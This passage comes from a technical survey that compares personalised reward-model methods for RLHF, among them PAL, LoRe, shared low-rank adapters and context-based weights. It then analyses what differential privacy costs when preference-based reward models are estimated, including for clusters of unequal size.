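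Their main test on text uses real Reddit posts and pairs of real summaries, but the preferences are simulated. A majority always prefers the longer summary and a minority always prefers the shorter one. The main baseline is P-DPO, a personalised form of DPO.

| Method | Accuracy for training users | Accuracy for new users |
|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone (DPO) | 58.9% | 55.4% |
| P-DPO, individual users | 91.0% | 55.3% |
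| P-DPO, five clusters | 91.1% | 54.6% |
| PAL-B, two prototypes | 92.8% | 91.6% |

PAL-B fits each new user's weights to ten of their comparisons. P-DPO treats all new users alike, so the 36-point gap mostly measures the benefit of adapting to new users at all. The task also makes adapting unusually easy, because a single choice between two summaries of different lengths reveals which group the user belongs to.

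Chen and colleagues also tested PAL on Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of real people's choices between generated images. They compared PAL-B with PickScore, a reward model with about 150 times as many trained parameters. On test pairs that do not overlap with PickScore's training data, PAL-B's accuracy was 70.5% and PickScore's was 68.0%. PAL-B beat PickScore even with one prototype, so the advantage did not depend on personalisation. Chen and colleagues suggest that such datasets are uniform because strict instructions lead annotators to apply the rubric instead of their own taste. To create disagreement, they tinted images red or blue and had one simulated group prefer red and the other blue. In the version with the most tinted pairs, PAL's accuracy was 95.2%, compared with 75.4% for a single reward model.

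### Weighted basis rewards: LoRe

*LoRe* has a simpler form. It learns $r$ basis rewards, and each user has non-negative weights on them that sum to one:

$$R_i(s,a) = w_i^\top \rho(s,a), \qquad \rho(s,a) = B^\top \phi(s,a).$$

The equation for $\rho$ gives the linear version, which the experiments use. The developer can instead make $\rho$ a small neural network, or also adjust earlier layers of the language model. PAL-B is a special case in which the $k$-th basis reward is $f(a)^\top g_k(s)$.

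Training minimises the sum of the users' average losses. A user with five comparisons therefore counts as much as a user with 500, whereas the joint likelihood in Park and colleagues' method gives the second user a hundred times as much influence. Equal weighting should help the model learn tastes that many occasional users share, but it also gives more influence to users whose few choices are mostly noise. For a new user, the developer keeps $\rho$ fixed and fits only $w_i$.

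The first experiment simulates users with PersonalLLM, a dataset in which ten reward models scored eight responses to each of about 10,000 prompts. Each simulated user is a set of random weights on those models. The 1,000 training users supplied 45 comparisons each, and 1,000 new users supplied nine each. In the most divided population, LoRe predicted 93.3% of the new users' choices, compared with 86.4% for a single reward model. In the least divided population, the figures were 96.1% and 93.1%.

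Users in the least divided population, which *LoRe* calls "near uniform", are still far from weighting all ten reward models equally. The sum of a user's squared weights is 1 if the user follows one reward model and 0.1 if the user weights all ten equally. Under the experiment's distributions, this sum averages 0.99 in the most divided population, 0.92 in the middle one and 0.55 in the least divided one. Ten hard clusters would fit the two more divided populations almost perfectly, so results on them give little evidence about the advantage of mixtures over clusters.

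The other two experiments use data from real people. In one, 40 paid workers compared summaries of Reddit posts. Half of them serve as training users and half as new users with 50 comparisons each. The other uses PRISM, a dataset of conversations that 1,500 people from 75 countries had with 21 language models. After excluding people with few conversations, it has 643 training users and 643 new users, with fewer than four comparisons each for fitting. VPL, one of the competing methods, uses a neural network to turn a user's comparisons into a numerical code, which it feeds to the reward model.

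| People | Comparisons per training user | Single reward model | VPL | PAL | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, training workers | 100 | 60.0% | 63.6% | 64.1% | 65.0% |
| Reddit, new workers | 100 | 60.0% | 62.1% | 64.9% | 66.2% |
| Reddit, training workers | 150 | 63.2% | 63.4% | 64.4% | 66.2% |
| Reddit, new workers | 150 | 64.3% | 62.7% | 63.8% | 66.7% |
| PRISM, training users | 3.8 | 64.0% | 64.6% | 70.8% | 71.0% |
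| PRISM, new users | 3.8 | 61.0% | 58.2% | 59.0% | 71.0% |

The figures are averages over 20 random splits, with standard deviations of 1 to 1.5 points. LoRe has the highest accuracy in every row, but on the Reddit data its lead over the single reward model shrinks when each of 20 workers provides 150 comparisons instead of 100. The lead falls from 5.0 to 3.0 points for training workers and from 6.2 to 2.4 points for new ones. The single model has 4,096 weights to fit with only 2,000 or 3,000 comparisons, so it probably still had too little data. The workers had labelled about 4,000 pairs each on average, so a test with much more data per worker would have been possible.

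The lead of ten points for new PRISM users is surprisingly large for so few comparisons. In the earlier example, members of two equally large clusters pick the first answer with probability 0.7 and 0.3, respectively. The clusters disagree on every comparison, so a single model is right half the time. Assigning each user to a cluster from three comparisons raises this to 61%. A gain of about ten points therefore requires people to differ on most comparisons or to be very consistent in their choices.

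LoRe's basis rewards may also form a better average model. One could test this by giving all new users equal weights on the basis rewards, which produces a single linear reward model. If that model came close to 71%, the personal weights would explain little of the gain.

### A shared half of an adapter: P-ShareLoRA

The models so far personalise only the last step of the reward. *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* personalises weight matrices inside the model. If $\Theta_0$ is such a matrix with $d_1$ rows and $d_2$ columns, user $i$ gets

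$$\Theta_i = \Theta_0 + B W_i,$$

where all users share $B$, with $r$ columns, and $W_i$ is a personal matrix with $r$ rows. This is more flexible than a weighted sum of fixed features, but it requires many more personal parameters. With $r = 8$ and $d_2 = 4096$, $W_i$ has 32,768 entries, while a linear model in the shared subspace needs eight per user. The method therefore seems better suited to annotators with thousands of comparisons than to customers with five.

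Its error bound does not assume that a perfect shared subspace exists. Let $b_i$ be the squared distance between user $i$'s true update to $\Theta_0$ and its best approximation within the $r$ strongest shared directions, and let $\bar b$ be the average of $b_i$ over all users. Without constants and logarithms, the suboptimality gap for user $i$ is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{r(d_1 + N d_2)}{\lambda_r N m} + \frac{r d_2}{m} + \frac{\sqrt{\bar b}}{\lambda_r} + b_i}.$$

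As before, $\lambda_r$ measures the strength of the weakest shared direction. More comparisons shrink the first two terms but not the last two, which are the bias from restricting everyone to $r$ directions. Diversity within those directions improves the bound because it raises $\lambda_r$, but any diversity beyond them raises $\bar b$ and worsens the bound.

Suppose 99% of users fit the shared directions exactly, and the remaining 1% need an update of length 1 in a direction outside them. Then $\bar b = 0.01$, so the third term is $0.1/\lambda_r$ for everybody, and the 1% have an additional $b_i = 1$. Because of the nested square roots, $\bar b$ has to be 16 times smaller to halve the third term's contribution to the gap.

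The experiment uses the five most active workers in the Reddit summary data. *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* reports an accuracy of 74.65% with Llama-3 8B, compared with 73.25% for the best competing method. With the older GPT-J 6B, the accuracies are 66.93% and 66.13%. Replacing GPT-J with Llama-3 raised the method's accuracy by almost eight points, while its advantage over the best competing method was about one point. A result from five workers is weak evidence about a large population, and these accuracies are for workers in the training data, not new ones.

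### Weights from known characteristics: LoCo-RLHF

A developer may know something about users before they compare any responses. *Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback* uses this information directly. If the vector $c_i$ lists $q$ characteristics of user $i$, such as age and education, the reward is

$$R_i(s,a) = c_i^\top A\, \phi(s,a),$$

where $A$ is a $q \times d$ matrix of rank $r$. An entry of $A$ might specify how much the liking for detailed answers increases with education. Everybody shares $A$, and only the characteristics are personal.

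The reward weights $\theta_i = A^\top c_i$ all lie in an $r$-dimensional subspace because $A$ has rank $r$. If $c_i$ has a 1 for the user's group, out of $K$ groups, and zeros elsewhere, the rows of $A$ are the groups' reward weights and the model reduces to the basic clustered model.

The low rank reduces the number of parameters from $qd$ to about $r(q + d)$. With 20 characteristics, 1,024 features and $r = 3$, the number falls from 20,480 to 3,132. The bound on the suboptimality gap is of order $\sqrt{r(q+d)/n}$, where $n$ is the total number of comparisons. It has no term for the number of comparisons per user, because nothing else about a user needs to be estimated once their characteristics are known. A new user therefore gets a personal reward model before making any comparisons.

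The drawback is that two people with the same recorded characteristics always get the same reward model. If one 40-year-old engineer likes long answers and another likes short ones, the model treats their disagreement as noise, however many comparisons they provide. One could add a personal vector $w_i$ to the predicted one and let it grow as comparisons come in, which would combine this model with LoRe.

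The paper also considers a shift in the population, for example when college students supply the comparisons but preschool children use the product. Known characteristics such as age help with this only if they vary enough in the training data. If nearly all annotators are 20 years old, any estimate of how age affects taste is a guess. The method therefore chooses responses using a pessimistic estimate of the reward.

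In simulations and on PersonalLLM, LoCo-RLHF had smaller suboptimality gaps than both a method that uses the fitted rewards without adjustment and Zhu and colleagues' pessimistic method, which has no rank limit. Its advantage was largest when the true rank was low and there were many features. But the rewards in PersonalLLM come from reward models, so these results do not show that people's recorded characteristics predict their preferences.

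### Hard clusters or mixtures

When a user has made only five comparisons, assigning them to a single cluster can give a more extreme prediction than mixing the clusters' reward models. Suppose two clusters prefer the first answer with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and the user chooses it in three of the five comparisons. Hard assignment then predicts a probability of 0.7 that the user will choose it next time. A mixture of the two reward models can produce any probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the best-fitting mixture predicts 0.6.

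If the user belongs to the first cluster, hard assignment predicts the right probability 84% of the time and is off by 0.4 otherwise, for an average error of 0.065, compared with 0.083 for the mixture. For a user halfway between the clusters, who votes for each answer with probability 0.5, hard assignment is always off by 0.2 and the mixture by 0.14 on average. Both methods favour the same answer after any given vote, so the choice between them affects the predicted strength of a preference more than its direction.

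Clustering compares more favorably with mixing when there are more clusters. By the rough count from earlier, choosing among eight clusters adds $\log 8 \approx 2.1$ unknowns per user, while mixing eight prototypes adds seven free weights. With five comparisons per user, the error is about 0.4 for choosing a cluster and 1.4 for mixing, though these numbers are meaningful only relative to each other. With 50 comparisons, the errors fall to 0.04 and 0.14. By then, the error from forcing a user who falls between clusters into one of them may be larger than either, and it doesn't shrink with more data.

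Soft assignment by EM cannot replace a mixture, because its probabilities measure uncertainty about which cluster a user belongs to. That uncertainty disappears as votes accumulate, even for a user who belongs to neither cluster. If the two clusters predict vote probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, then 100 votes split 54 to 46 give odds of $(7/3)^8$, or about 880 to 1, and EM gives the first cluster a probability of 99.9%. A mixture fitted to the same votes predicts a vote probability of 0.54.

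The mixture weights in PAL and LoRe are non-negative and sum to one, so every user has to lie between the prototypes. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that PAL will not generalise to new users outside this region. In the necklace example, clusters 1 to 3 have weights of (2, 1), (−2, 1) and (0, 3) on detail and warmth, so every mixture of them has a weight of at least 1 on warmth. A newcomer with weights (0, −2) dislikes warm answers. If two answers are equally detailed and one is warmer by 0.5, this person picks the warmer one with probability 0.27, while every mixture predicts at least 0.62.

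Hard clusters fit this user just as badly. Unrestricted weights, as in Park and colleagues' method, could represent the user's taste, because it lies in the subspace of detail and warmth, but they are harder to estimate from a few comparisons.

Clusters need only $K$ language models, but mixtures don't necessarily need one per user. *LoRe* cites earlier work that trains one language model per basis reward and combines them for any set of weights when a user asks a question. Some of these methods merge the models' parameters and others combine their outputs. The developer then trains $r$ models, but must either merge them for each set of weights or run several for each response. Clusters are simpler, and the developer can check each cluster's model before anyone uses it.

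*LoRe* objects to clusters because categories such as demographics or personality types overlook differences within each group. The objection is strong against groups chosen in advance, as in SharedRep-RLHF, and it also applies to LoCo-RLHF when its few characteristics miss what people disagree about. Clusters learned from people's choices at least divide users by their tastes, but they still ignore differences within each cluster. Whether this matters much depends on whether tastes form separate groups or spread out evenly.

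The experiments offer little evidence on that question. In Chen and colleagues' test with simulated Reddit users, P-DPO did equally well with five clusters and with individual users, but the simulation contained exactly two types of user. PersonalLLM's users are also close to discrete types by design. A fair test would fit clusters and mixtures to the same features and real users, and vary the number of comparisons per user.

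For now, a reasonable approach is to start a newcomer in the most likely cluster and switch to individual mixture weights once those weights predict held-out choices better. Both can use the same $B$, so the switch doesn't require retraining it.

### Replications and a 2026 benchmark

*LoRe* reports mixed results for PAL and VPL, in the closest thing to a replication of those methods on real people. For new Reddit workers, both methods beat a single reward model when training workers supplied 100 comparisons each, but did worse than it when they supplied 150. For new PRISM users, PAL was two points worse than the single model and VPL almost three points worse. PAL's 91.6% accuracy for new users in the simulation is therefore little evidence of how well it adapts to real ones. However, a competitor's version of a method may be less well tuned than the original, so these failures are weaker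 evidence than an independent test would provide.

Hard clusters did no better with real annotators in the test by Shashidhar and colleagues described earlier, where accuracy stayed close to chance.

*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can predict user-specific preferences in three domains: art and entertainment, lifestyle and personal development, and society and culture. The best general-purpose model, Gemini-3-Flash, was less than 76% accurate in each domain. An oracle was nearly perfect, so the errors aren't just due to questions without a right answer.

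The benchmark's results only partly support its conclusion that success at personalisation does not depend directly on model size. InternLM2-7B, a fairly small reward model, reached 75.0% on society and culture, close to the ceiling for frontier models. But the 1.8-billion-parameter version reached only 55.8% in that domain and trailed the larger version by 13 to 19 points in all three domains. Size clearly helps up to a point, and models that learn from a user's own choices might reduce the remaining errors. Measuring how much a shared subspace can reduce them requires comparing it with a single reward model trained on the same features and the same people.

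## What privacy costs when a linear reward model is estimated

None of the reward models compared so far has a privacy guarantee. Adding one makes the estimated weights less accurate, by an amount that depends on who adds the noise and how many comparisons each model is trained on. The simplest case is a single linear reward model for the whole population.

### Flipping the choices

Under local label privacy, annotators randomise their choices before anyone else sees them. Randomised response reports the true choice with probability

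$$q = \frac{e^\varepsilon}{1+e^\varepsilon}$$

and the opposite choice otherwise. At $\varepsilon = 1$, $q$ is 0.73. Changing the true choice changes the probability of any report by a factor of at most $q/(1-q) = e^\varepsilon$, which is what the definition of privacy requires.

The flips pull the probability of each reported choice towards 0.5. The reader with weights (2, 1) on detail and warmth picks the long necklace answer with probability 0.77, but at $\varepsilon = 1$ reports it with probability 0.73 × 0.77 + 0.27 × 0.23 = 0.62. An analyst who ignored the flips would estimate a reward gap of 0.51 instead of 1.2, and more data would not correct the error.

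The natural remedy is to put the flips into the likelihood. A report in favour of the first response then has probability

$$q\,\sigma(\theta^\top x) + (1-q)\big(1-\sigma(\theta^\top x)\big).$$

This describes the data correctly, but the resulting loss is not convex, so gradient descent can get stuck far from the best weights. In ordinary logistic regression, the loss on a vote grows without limit as the probability the model gives that vote approaches zero. Here the report could always be a flip, so at $\varepsilon = 1$ its probability never falls below 0.27 and the loss levels off at 1.3, which makes it non-convex. Chowdhury and colleagues prove an error bound for this estimator only when $\varepsilon > 2R$, where $R$ is the largest absolute reward. With rewards between −1 and 1, that rules out any $\varepsilon$ of 2 or less.

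The restriction probably comes from their proof, which requires convexity, rather than from the estimator. *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* uses a different argument to bound the error of the same maximum-likelihood estimate for every $\varepsilon > 0$. But that argument requires finding the exact maximum, which may be hard.

Chowdhury and colleagues' own solution is a loss that is convex at every $\varepsilon$. For a report in favour of the first response, it is

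$$-q \log \sigma(\theta^\top x) + (1-q)\log\big(1-\sigma(\theta^\top x)\big),$$

and for the second response the two probabilities swap places. Averaged over the random flips, this equals $2q-1$ times the ordinary logistic loss on the true choice, so the flips no longer bias the weights. The same estimator is a logistic regression with stretched labels. At $\varepsilon = 1$, one codes the reports as 1.58 and −0.58 instead of 1 and 0. If 62.4% of reports favour the long necklace answer, the average label is 0.624 × 1.58 − 0.376 × 0.58 = 0.77, which is the true share.

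Stretching the labels also amplifies the noise. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the labels are 10.5 and −9.5. With few reports, the average label can exceed 1, and the loss then keeps falling as the weights grow. If one comparison is shown repeatedly at $\varepsilon = 1$, this happens whenever more than 73% of the reports agree, for example four out of five. Ordinary logistic regression has this problem only when the votes are unanimous. The cap on the length of the weights therefore matters more under randomised response, especially for small clusters.

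### How much more data the flips require

Chowdhury and colleagues measure the error in the reward gaps, squared and averaged over the comparisons in the data. Without privacy it is of order $d/n$. They prove that every method with local label privacy has a squared error of at least a constant times

$$\frac{d}{n} + \frac{d}{(e^\varepsilon-1)^2\, n}$$

once $n$ is large enough. Ignoring constants, a developer therefore needs $1 + 1/(e^\varepsilon-1)^2$ times as many comparisons to reach the same accuracy as without privacy. In their upper bound for the corrected loss, the squared error grows by a larger factor, $\big((e^\varepsilon+1)/(e^\varepsilon-1)\big)^2$.

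| $\varepsilon$ | Probability of reporting the true choice | Extra data by the lower bound | Extra data by the upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 1.02 times | 1.7 times |
| 1 | 0.73 | 1.3 times | 4.7 times |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 3.4 times | 17 times |
| 0.1 | 0.52 | 91 times | 401 times |

The two factors never differ by more than a factor of 5, so the bounds agree up to constants as long as rewards are bounded. The last column is more realistic for planning. When two responses are about equally good, a report at $\varepsilon = 1$ contains only $(2q-1)^2 = 21\%$ of the statistical information in the true choice, so even the best analysis needs 4.7 times as many reports as true choices. The loss is greater for lopsided comparisons. If 95% of people would pick the first response, learning the reward gap equally well takes about 20 times as many reports as true choices.

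Privacy also adds more error when annotators choose among more than two responses. With $J$ responses, the mechanism reports the true favourite with probability $e^\varepsilon/(e^\varepsilon + J - 1)$, which is 0.58 for three responses at $\varepsilon = 1$. The privacy factor in Chowdhury and colleagues' bound on the squared error rises from 4.7 for two responses to 7.5 for three. Chidambaram and colleagues used three-way choices to detect hidden groups in data without annotator identities, so their method needs more data under local privacy.

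### Adding the noise once

A trusted party that sees the true choices only has to hide the effect of a single vote on the final weights. Chowdhury and colleagues use objective perturbation for this. They draw one random vector $v$ with independent, normally distributed entries and minimise

$$L(\theta) + \frac{\beta}{2}\|\theta\|^2 + v^\top\theta,$$

where $L$ is the usual logistic loss and $\beta$ sets a penalty on large weights. The last term tilts the loss in a random direction.

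To see why this protects a vote, suppose an observer knows the released weights and every vote except one. At the minimum, the gradient of the first two terms equals $-v$, so the observer can compute what $v$ must have been for each of the two possible votes. These two values differ by exactly the difference vector of that comparison. If the noise $v$ is much larger than that vector, both values are about equally plausible and the observer learns little about the vote.

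For feature vectors of length at most 1, Chowdhury and colleagues set the standard deviation of each entry of $v$ to $\sqrt{8\log(2/\delta)+4\varepsilon}\,/\,\varepsilon$. This is about 10 when $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, while changing one vote moves the gradient by at most 2.

The size of $v$ doesn't depend on $n$, but the data's influence on the weights grows in proportion to $n$, so the error due to privacy falls as $1/(\varepsilon n)$. This is faster than the sampling error, which falls as $1/\sqrt n$. Randomised response adds noise to every vote, so its privacy error falls only as $1/\sqrt n$. With a hundred times as much data, the privacy error shrinks by a factor of 100 in the central version and 10 in the local one.

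The dimension matters more than before. For $\delta = 0$, Chowdhury and colleagues prove a lower bound on the squared error of order

$$\frac{d}{n} + \frac{d^2}{n^2\varepsilon^2}.$$

The two terms are equal at $n = d/\varepsilon^2$. With 1,024 features, that is 1,024 comparisons at $\varepsilon = 1$ and 102,400 at $\varepsilon = 0.1$. In practice one would need more, because the formula leaves out constants and the variance of the noise alone is about 100 at $\varepsilon = 1$. The paper's upper bound falls at the right rate as $n$ and $\varepsilon$ grow, but the paper does not settle how the bound should depend on $d$.

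The same algorithm can protect the prompt and the responses along with the choice. According to their proof, this requires about four times as much noise and a minimum value for $\beta$. They leave a local version for whole records to future work.

Their simulations cover 1,000 to 10,000 comparisons at $\varepsilon$ = 0.1, 0.5 and 1, with 100 repetitions each. In the results shown, which are for five features, the non-private estimate is the most accurate, followed by objective perturbation and then randomised response. The theory predicts this order, but the test is easy because it has only five weights, compared with a thousand or more in a typical reward model, and because the central method uses a loose $\delta$ of 0.001. Abadi and colleagues recommend keeping $\delta$ below $1/n$, and 0.001 is ten times that limit at 10,000 comparisons. Randomised response at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ is nearly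 useless here, since 10,000 randomised votes contain about as much information as 25 true ones.

### Private rewards and an untouched language model

A reward model is useful only if it improves a language model's responses. Cho and Sun add noise for privacy only when they estimate the reward model, because post-processing preserves the privacy guarantee in every later step.

They argue partly that DP-SGD can estimate a linear reward model without clipping any gradients. If features have length at most 1, the gradient for one comparison is never longer than 2, so with a clipping threshold of 2 the only distortion is noise that averages out to zero. When the language model itself is trained, the gradient contains the term $\nabla\pi/\pi$, where $\pi$ is the probability of a response. This term has no upper limit because $\pi$ can be close to zero, so clipping is unavoidable and biases the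 result. Pipelines that make both stages private also have to split either the data or the privacy budget between the stages.

Cho and Sun judge a language model by its average reward minus $1/\eta$ times its KL divergence from a reference model, a standard measure of how far the two models' response probabilities differ. A larger $\eta$ lets the model move further from the reference. Apart from constants and logarithms, their method loses at most

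$$\eta\left(\frac{d}{n} + \frac{d}{n^2\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

compared with the best possible model. For fixed $\eta$, they prove that every private method must in the worst case lose at least a constant times $d/n$. Privacy raises this minimum to the smaller of $d/(n^2\varepsilon^2)$ and $1/(n\varepsilon)$ whenever that is larger than $d/n$.

When $n$ is above $1/\varepsilon^2$, the sampling error $d/n$ dominates both bounds, and privacy hardly affects the rate. Between $d/\varepsilon$ and $1/\varepsilon^2$, privacy dominates and the bounds still match. With fewer than $d/\varepsilon$ comparisons, the lower bound weakens to $1/(n\varepsilon)$, so a better method might exist. The middle range exists only when $\varepsilon < 1/d$. With 1,024 features, that requires an $\varepsilon$ below 0.001, which is far stricter than any value in the paper's experiments.

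Their conclusion that privacy does not worsen the dependence on the dimension also looks too optimistic. The bound treats the variance of the difference vectors along their least variable direction as a constant. If feature vectors have length at most 1, the variances along all $d$ directions add up to at most 4, so the smallest is at most $4/d$. The standard rate for private gradient descent is inversely proportional to this smallest variance. Including that factor makes the privacy term at least $d^2/(n^2\varepsilon^2)$, the same order as in Chowdhury and colleagues' lower bound. For 1,024 features and $\varepsilon = 1$, the privacy term then stops dominating at about 1,024 comparisons, rather than at the single comparison implied by the threshold of $1/\varepsilon^2$.

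In simulations with seven features, 1,000 comparisons and $\varepsilon = 1$, Cho and Sun compare their method with a private version of DPO and with a pipeline that privatises both stages. At $\eta = 0.5$, the losses are 0.024 for their method, 0.059 for the two-stage pipeline and 0.270 for private DPO. Both alternatives do worse than the reference model, which uses no preference data. At $\eta = 1$, private DPO matches their method. At $\eta = 2$, private DPO has a lower loss than their method with 100 comparisons (0.176 against 0.323) but a higher one with 1,000 (0.093 against 0.070). Errors in the reward matter more when the language model is optimised more strongly for it, so the method's advantage is clearest when the model has to stay close to the reference.

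They also tested it on HH-RLHF, a public dataset of preferences about helpful and harmless responses, with 32,000 training pairs and features from a small Gemma model. The private reward model gave the preferred response the higher score on 58.9% of test pairs at $\varepsilon = 0.5$, 59.4% at 1 and 59.7% at 2. The two competing methods reached 52% to 53%.

This comparison is imperfect because the competitors have no explicit reward. Cho and Sun score them by the total log-probability of each response, which tends to be lower for longer responses. The competitors also train 102,400 parameters under noise, compared with 2,049 for the reward model. Without a non-private version of the same reward model, we can't tell how much privacy reduced accuracy. Quadrupling $\varepsilon$ raised accuracy by less than one point, which suggests that at this sample size the fixed features limited accuracy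 more than the noise did.

Leaving the language model untouched also has a drawback, because re-ranking can't produce a good response that the language model didn't generate. In one example, a user asked for a chief executive's phone number. The reward model picked an invented number when it chose among two or four candidate responses, and it picked a refusal only when there were eight or more.

### KL-regularised learning from flipped choices

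*Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* combines randomised response with the same kind of objective. The method fits a reward by maximum likelihood, lowers it where data are sparse, and derives the language model from the result. That model's loss relative to the best model is of order $1/\big((e^\varepsilon-1)^2 n\big)$ for $\varepsilon$ up to 1, and a matching lower bound shows that no method can improve on this order at large $n$.

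Earlier work on local privacy without the KL term had a rate of $1/\big((e^\varepsilon-1)\sqrt n\big)$. The new rate is faster because the regularised objective is curved around its optimum, so halving the reward error cuts the loss to a quarter. But the two rates are for different losses, and the reward estimates are no more accurate than before.

The online version lets the developer choose which responses to show next. Its total loss over $T$ rounds grows only with $\log T$, again divided by $(e^\varepsilon-1)^2$. The online algorithm requires too much computation to run, so the experiments cover only the offline version. They use 38,821 preference pairs and a Llama model with one billion parameters.

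| Method | Win rate on test pairs | Equivalent number of true choices |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 53.8% | none |
| Private, $\varepsilon$ = 0.1 | 53.0% | 97 |
| Private, $\varepsilon$ = 0.5 | 55.4% | 2,300 |
| Private, $\varepsilon$ = 2 | 60.7% | 22,500 |
| DPO without privacy | 70.4% | 38,821 |

The last column multiplies the number of pairs by the effective-sample factor $\big((e^\varepsilon-1)/(e^\varepsilon+1)\big)^2$ from the paper's theory. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the data hold only as much information as 97 unflipped choices, which explains why training achieved nothing. With 2,313 test pairs, each win rate has a margin of error of about two points, so the gain at $\varepsilon = 0.5$ may be chance. At $\varepsilon = 2$, the flips should remove less than half of the information in the data, yet the model trails DPO by almost ten points. Differences between the training methods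 probably explain some of that gap, and a non-private run of the same method would have shown how much.

*KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF* (2025) shows that randomly sampling a response from the KL-regularised optimum also provides privacy by itself.

### Dividing the comparisons among clusters

Suppose a developer splits $n$ comparisons equally among $K$ clusters and fits a separate private reward model to each. If cluster membership is fixed in advance, parallel composition lets every cluster use the full $\varepsilon$, but each model has only $n/K$ comparisons. The table gives the squared error of one cluster's model, omitting constants, where $c_\varepsilon$ is the factor by which randomised response increases that error.

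| Part of the squared error | One population | $K$ equal clusters | $K$ equal clusters, $r$ dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling, no privacy | $d/n$ | $dK/n$ | $rK/n$ |
| Local privacy, total | $c_\varepsilon\, d/n$ | $c_\varepsilon\, dK/n$ | $c_\varepsilon\, rK/n$ |
| Central privacy, added to sampling | $d^2/(n^2\varepsilon^2)$ | $d^2K^2/(n^2\varepsilon^2)$ | $r^2K^2/(n^2\varepsilon^2)$ |

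After taking square roots, the error under local privacy grows by a factor of $\sqrt K$, as it does without privacy, while the error that central privacy adds grows by a factor of $K$. Central privacy loses its advantage as clusters get smaller because each cluster needs its own noise vector, which is as large for a cluster of 500 comparisons as for one of 50,000.

Clustering raises the central privacy error, but projecting the features from $d$ to $r$ dimensions lowers it. With Gao and Yang's numbers, $K = 5$, $d = 1024$ and $r = 20$, clustering multiplies the error by 5 and the projection divides it by 51. The result is about a tenth of the privacy error for one unclustered model with all 1,024 features. Together, the two changes reduce the sampling error by a factor of only about 3, so privacy is a stronger reason than sampling error to use a low-dimensional subspace.

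Under label privacy, computing the projection from the difference vectors uses none of the privacy budget, because principal component analysis doesn't involve the choices. The projection has to be computed privately when the prompts are sensitive or when the developer learns the subspace from people's choices.

### A large and a small cluster

Clusters are rarely equal in size. The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not come from any of the papers. Out of 10,000 comparisons, 9,500 belong to a large cluster and 500 to a small one. The features have already been reduced to 20 dimensions, and feature vectors have length at most 1. Difference vectors have a typical length of 1 and point in all 20 directions equally often. The true reward gaps have a standard deviation of 1 in both clusters. Privacy protects the labels of individual comparisons, with $\varepsilon = 1$ and, in the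 central version, $\delta = 10^{-5}$.

For weights close to the truth, one can approximate the logistic loss by a quadratic. In a cluster with $n_k$ comparisons, the mean squared error of the predicted reward gaps is then about

$$\frac{97}{n_k} \ \text{(no privacy)}, \qquad \frac{97}{n_k} + \frac{950{,}000}{n_k^2} \ \text{(central)}, \qquad \frac{530}{n_k} \ \text{(local)}.$$

The central formula uses Chowdhury and colleagues' noise level for objective perturbation, and the local formula uses their corrected loss. The table gives the square roots, which are on the same scale as the reward gaps.

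| | Large cluster (9,500) | Small cluster (500) |
|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 0.10 | 0.44 |
| Central privacy | 0.14 | 2.0 |
| Local privacy | 0.24 | 1.0 |

Central privacy barely affects the large cluster's reward model, but it makes the small cluster's model worse than predicting a gap of zero for every pair, which would have an error of 1.0. The large cluster's model would serve the small cluster about as well as its own, even if the two clusters had exactly opposite tastes. A cap or a penalty on the weights would limit the error, but mostly by pulling the predictions towards no preference.

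The small cluster's error is about four times the large cluster's without privacy, and 14 times under central privacy. The ratio grows because the sampling part of the squared error is inversely proportional to cluster size, while the privacy part is inversely proportional to the square of cluster size. The sampling part is therefore 19 times as large in the small cluster, and the privacy part is 19² = 361 times as large.

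Randomised response does better than objective perturbation in the small cluster, although it gives the stronger guarantee. Its total noise grows with the number of comparisons, and at 500 comparisons it is still smaller than the fixed noise vector that objective perturbation adds. A trusted party could therefore use randomised response in clusters with fewer than about 2,200 comparisons and objective perturbation in the others. A tighter calibration of the noise would lower this threshold. Reducing the small cluster's error to 0.5 takes about 390 comparisons without privacy and more than 2,100 with either method.

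Estimation would also fail for the large cluster without the projection to 20 dimensions. By the same calculation, its error under central privacy would be 5.3 if the difference vectors were spread over all 1,024 directions.

### Unequal losses in other private models

Work on classifiers has found the same pattern in practice. *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (2025) credits Bagdasaryan and co-authors with first showing that DP-SGD reduces accuracy unequally across groups. Later studies it reviews found that slight imbalances between groups can cause this effect, that weak privacy guarantees can also cause it, and that it occurs with images, text and audio. Very strong privacy can make accuracy more equal again, but only because the model becomes more random for everyone.

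The effect has several causes, and not all of them apply to clustered reward models. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) derives three from its error bounds: differences between the groups' features, gradient clipping, and unequal amounts of data. Fitting a separate model for each cluster keeps the majority's preferences from overriding the minority's, but the clusters still have unequal amounts of data, and the calculation above shows how much this can matter.

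Clipping biases the estimate when groups share one reward model. Suppose 77% of votes favour the long necklace answer and 23% the short one. Without clipping, the gradients cancel when the model gives the long answer a probability of 0.77, because each of the rarer votes for the short answer produces a gradient 3.3 times as long. A clipping threshold of 0.25 shortens only those longer gradients, so training settles at 0.92 and the model estimates the minority's share as 8% instead of 23%. More data doesn't reduce this bias. A linear reward model can avoid it with a threshold that no gradient exceeds, as in Cho and Sun's simulations, but a higher threshold requires more noise.

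*Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping* (2025) sets a lower limit on the clipping threshold in methods that adjust it during training. The limit prevents the algorithm from clipping the gradients of minority groups too severely, and the paper reports significantly better accuracy for the worst-performing class. The limit does not address the shortage of data, so it would probably do little for the cluster with 500 comparisons.

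Studies summarised in *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (2026) find that under-represented groups are often more exposed to membership inference. The people whose reward models the noise degrades most may therefore also need its protection most, which is a reason against relaxing the guarantee for small clusters to make their reward models usable.

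## A private pipeline that clusters comparisons in a common subspace

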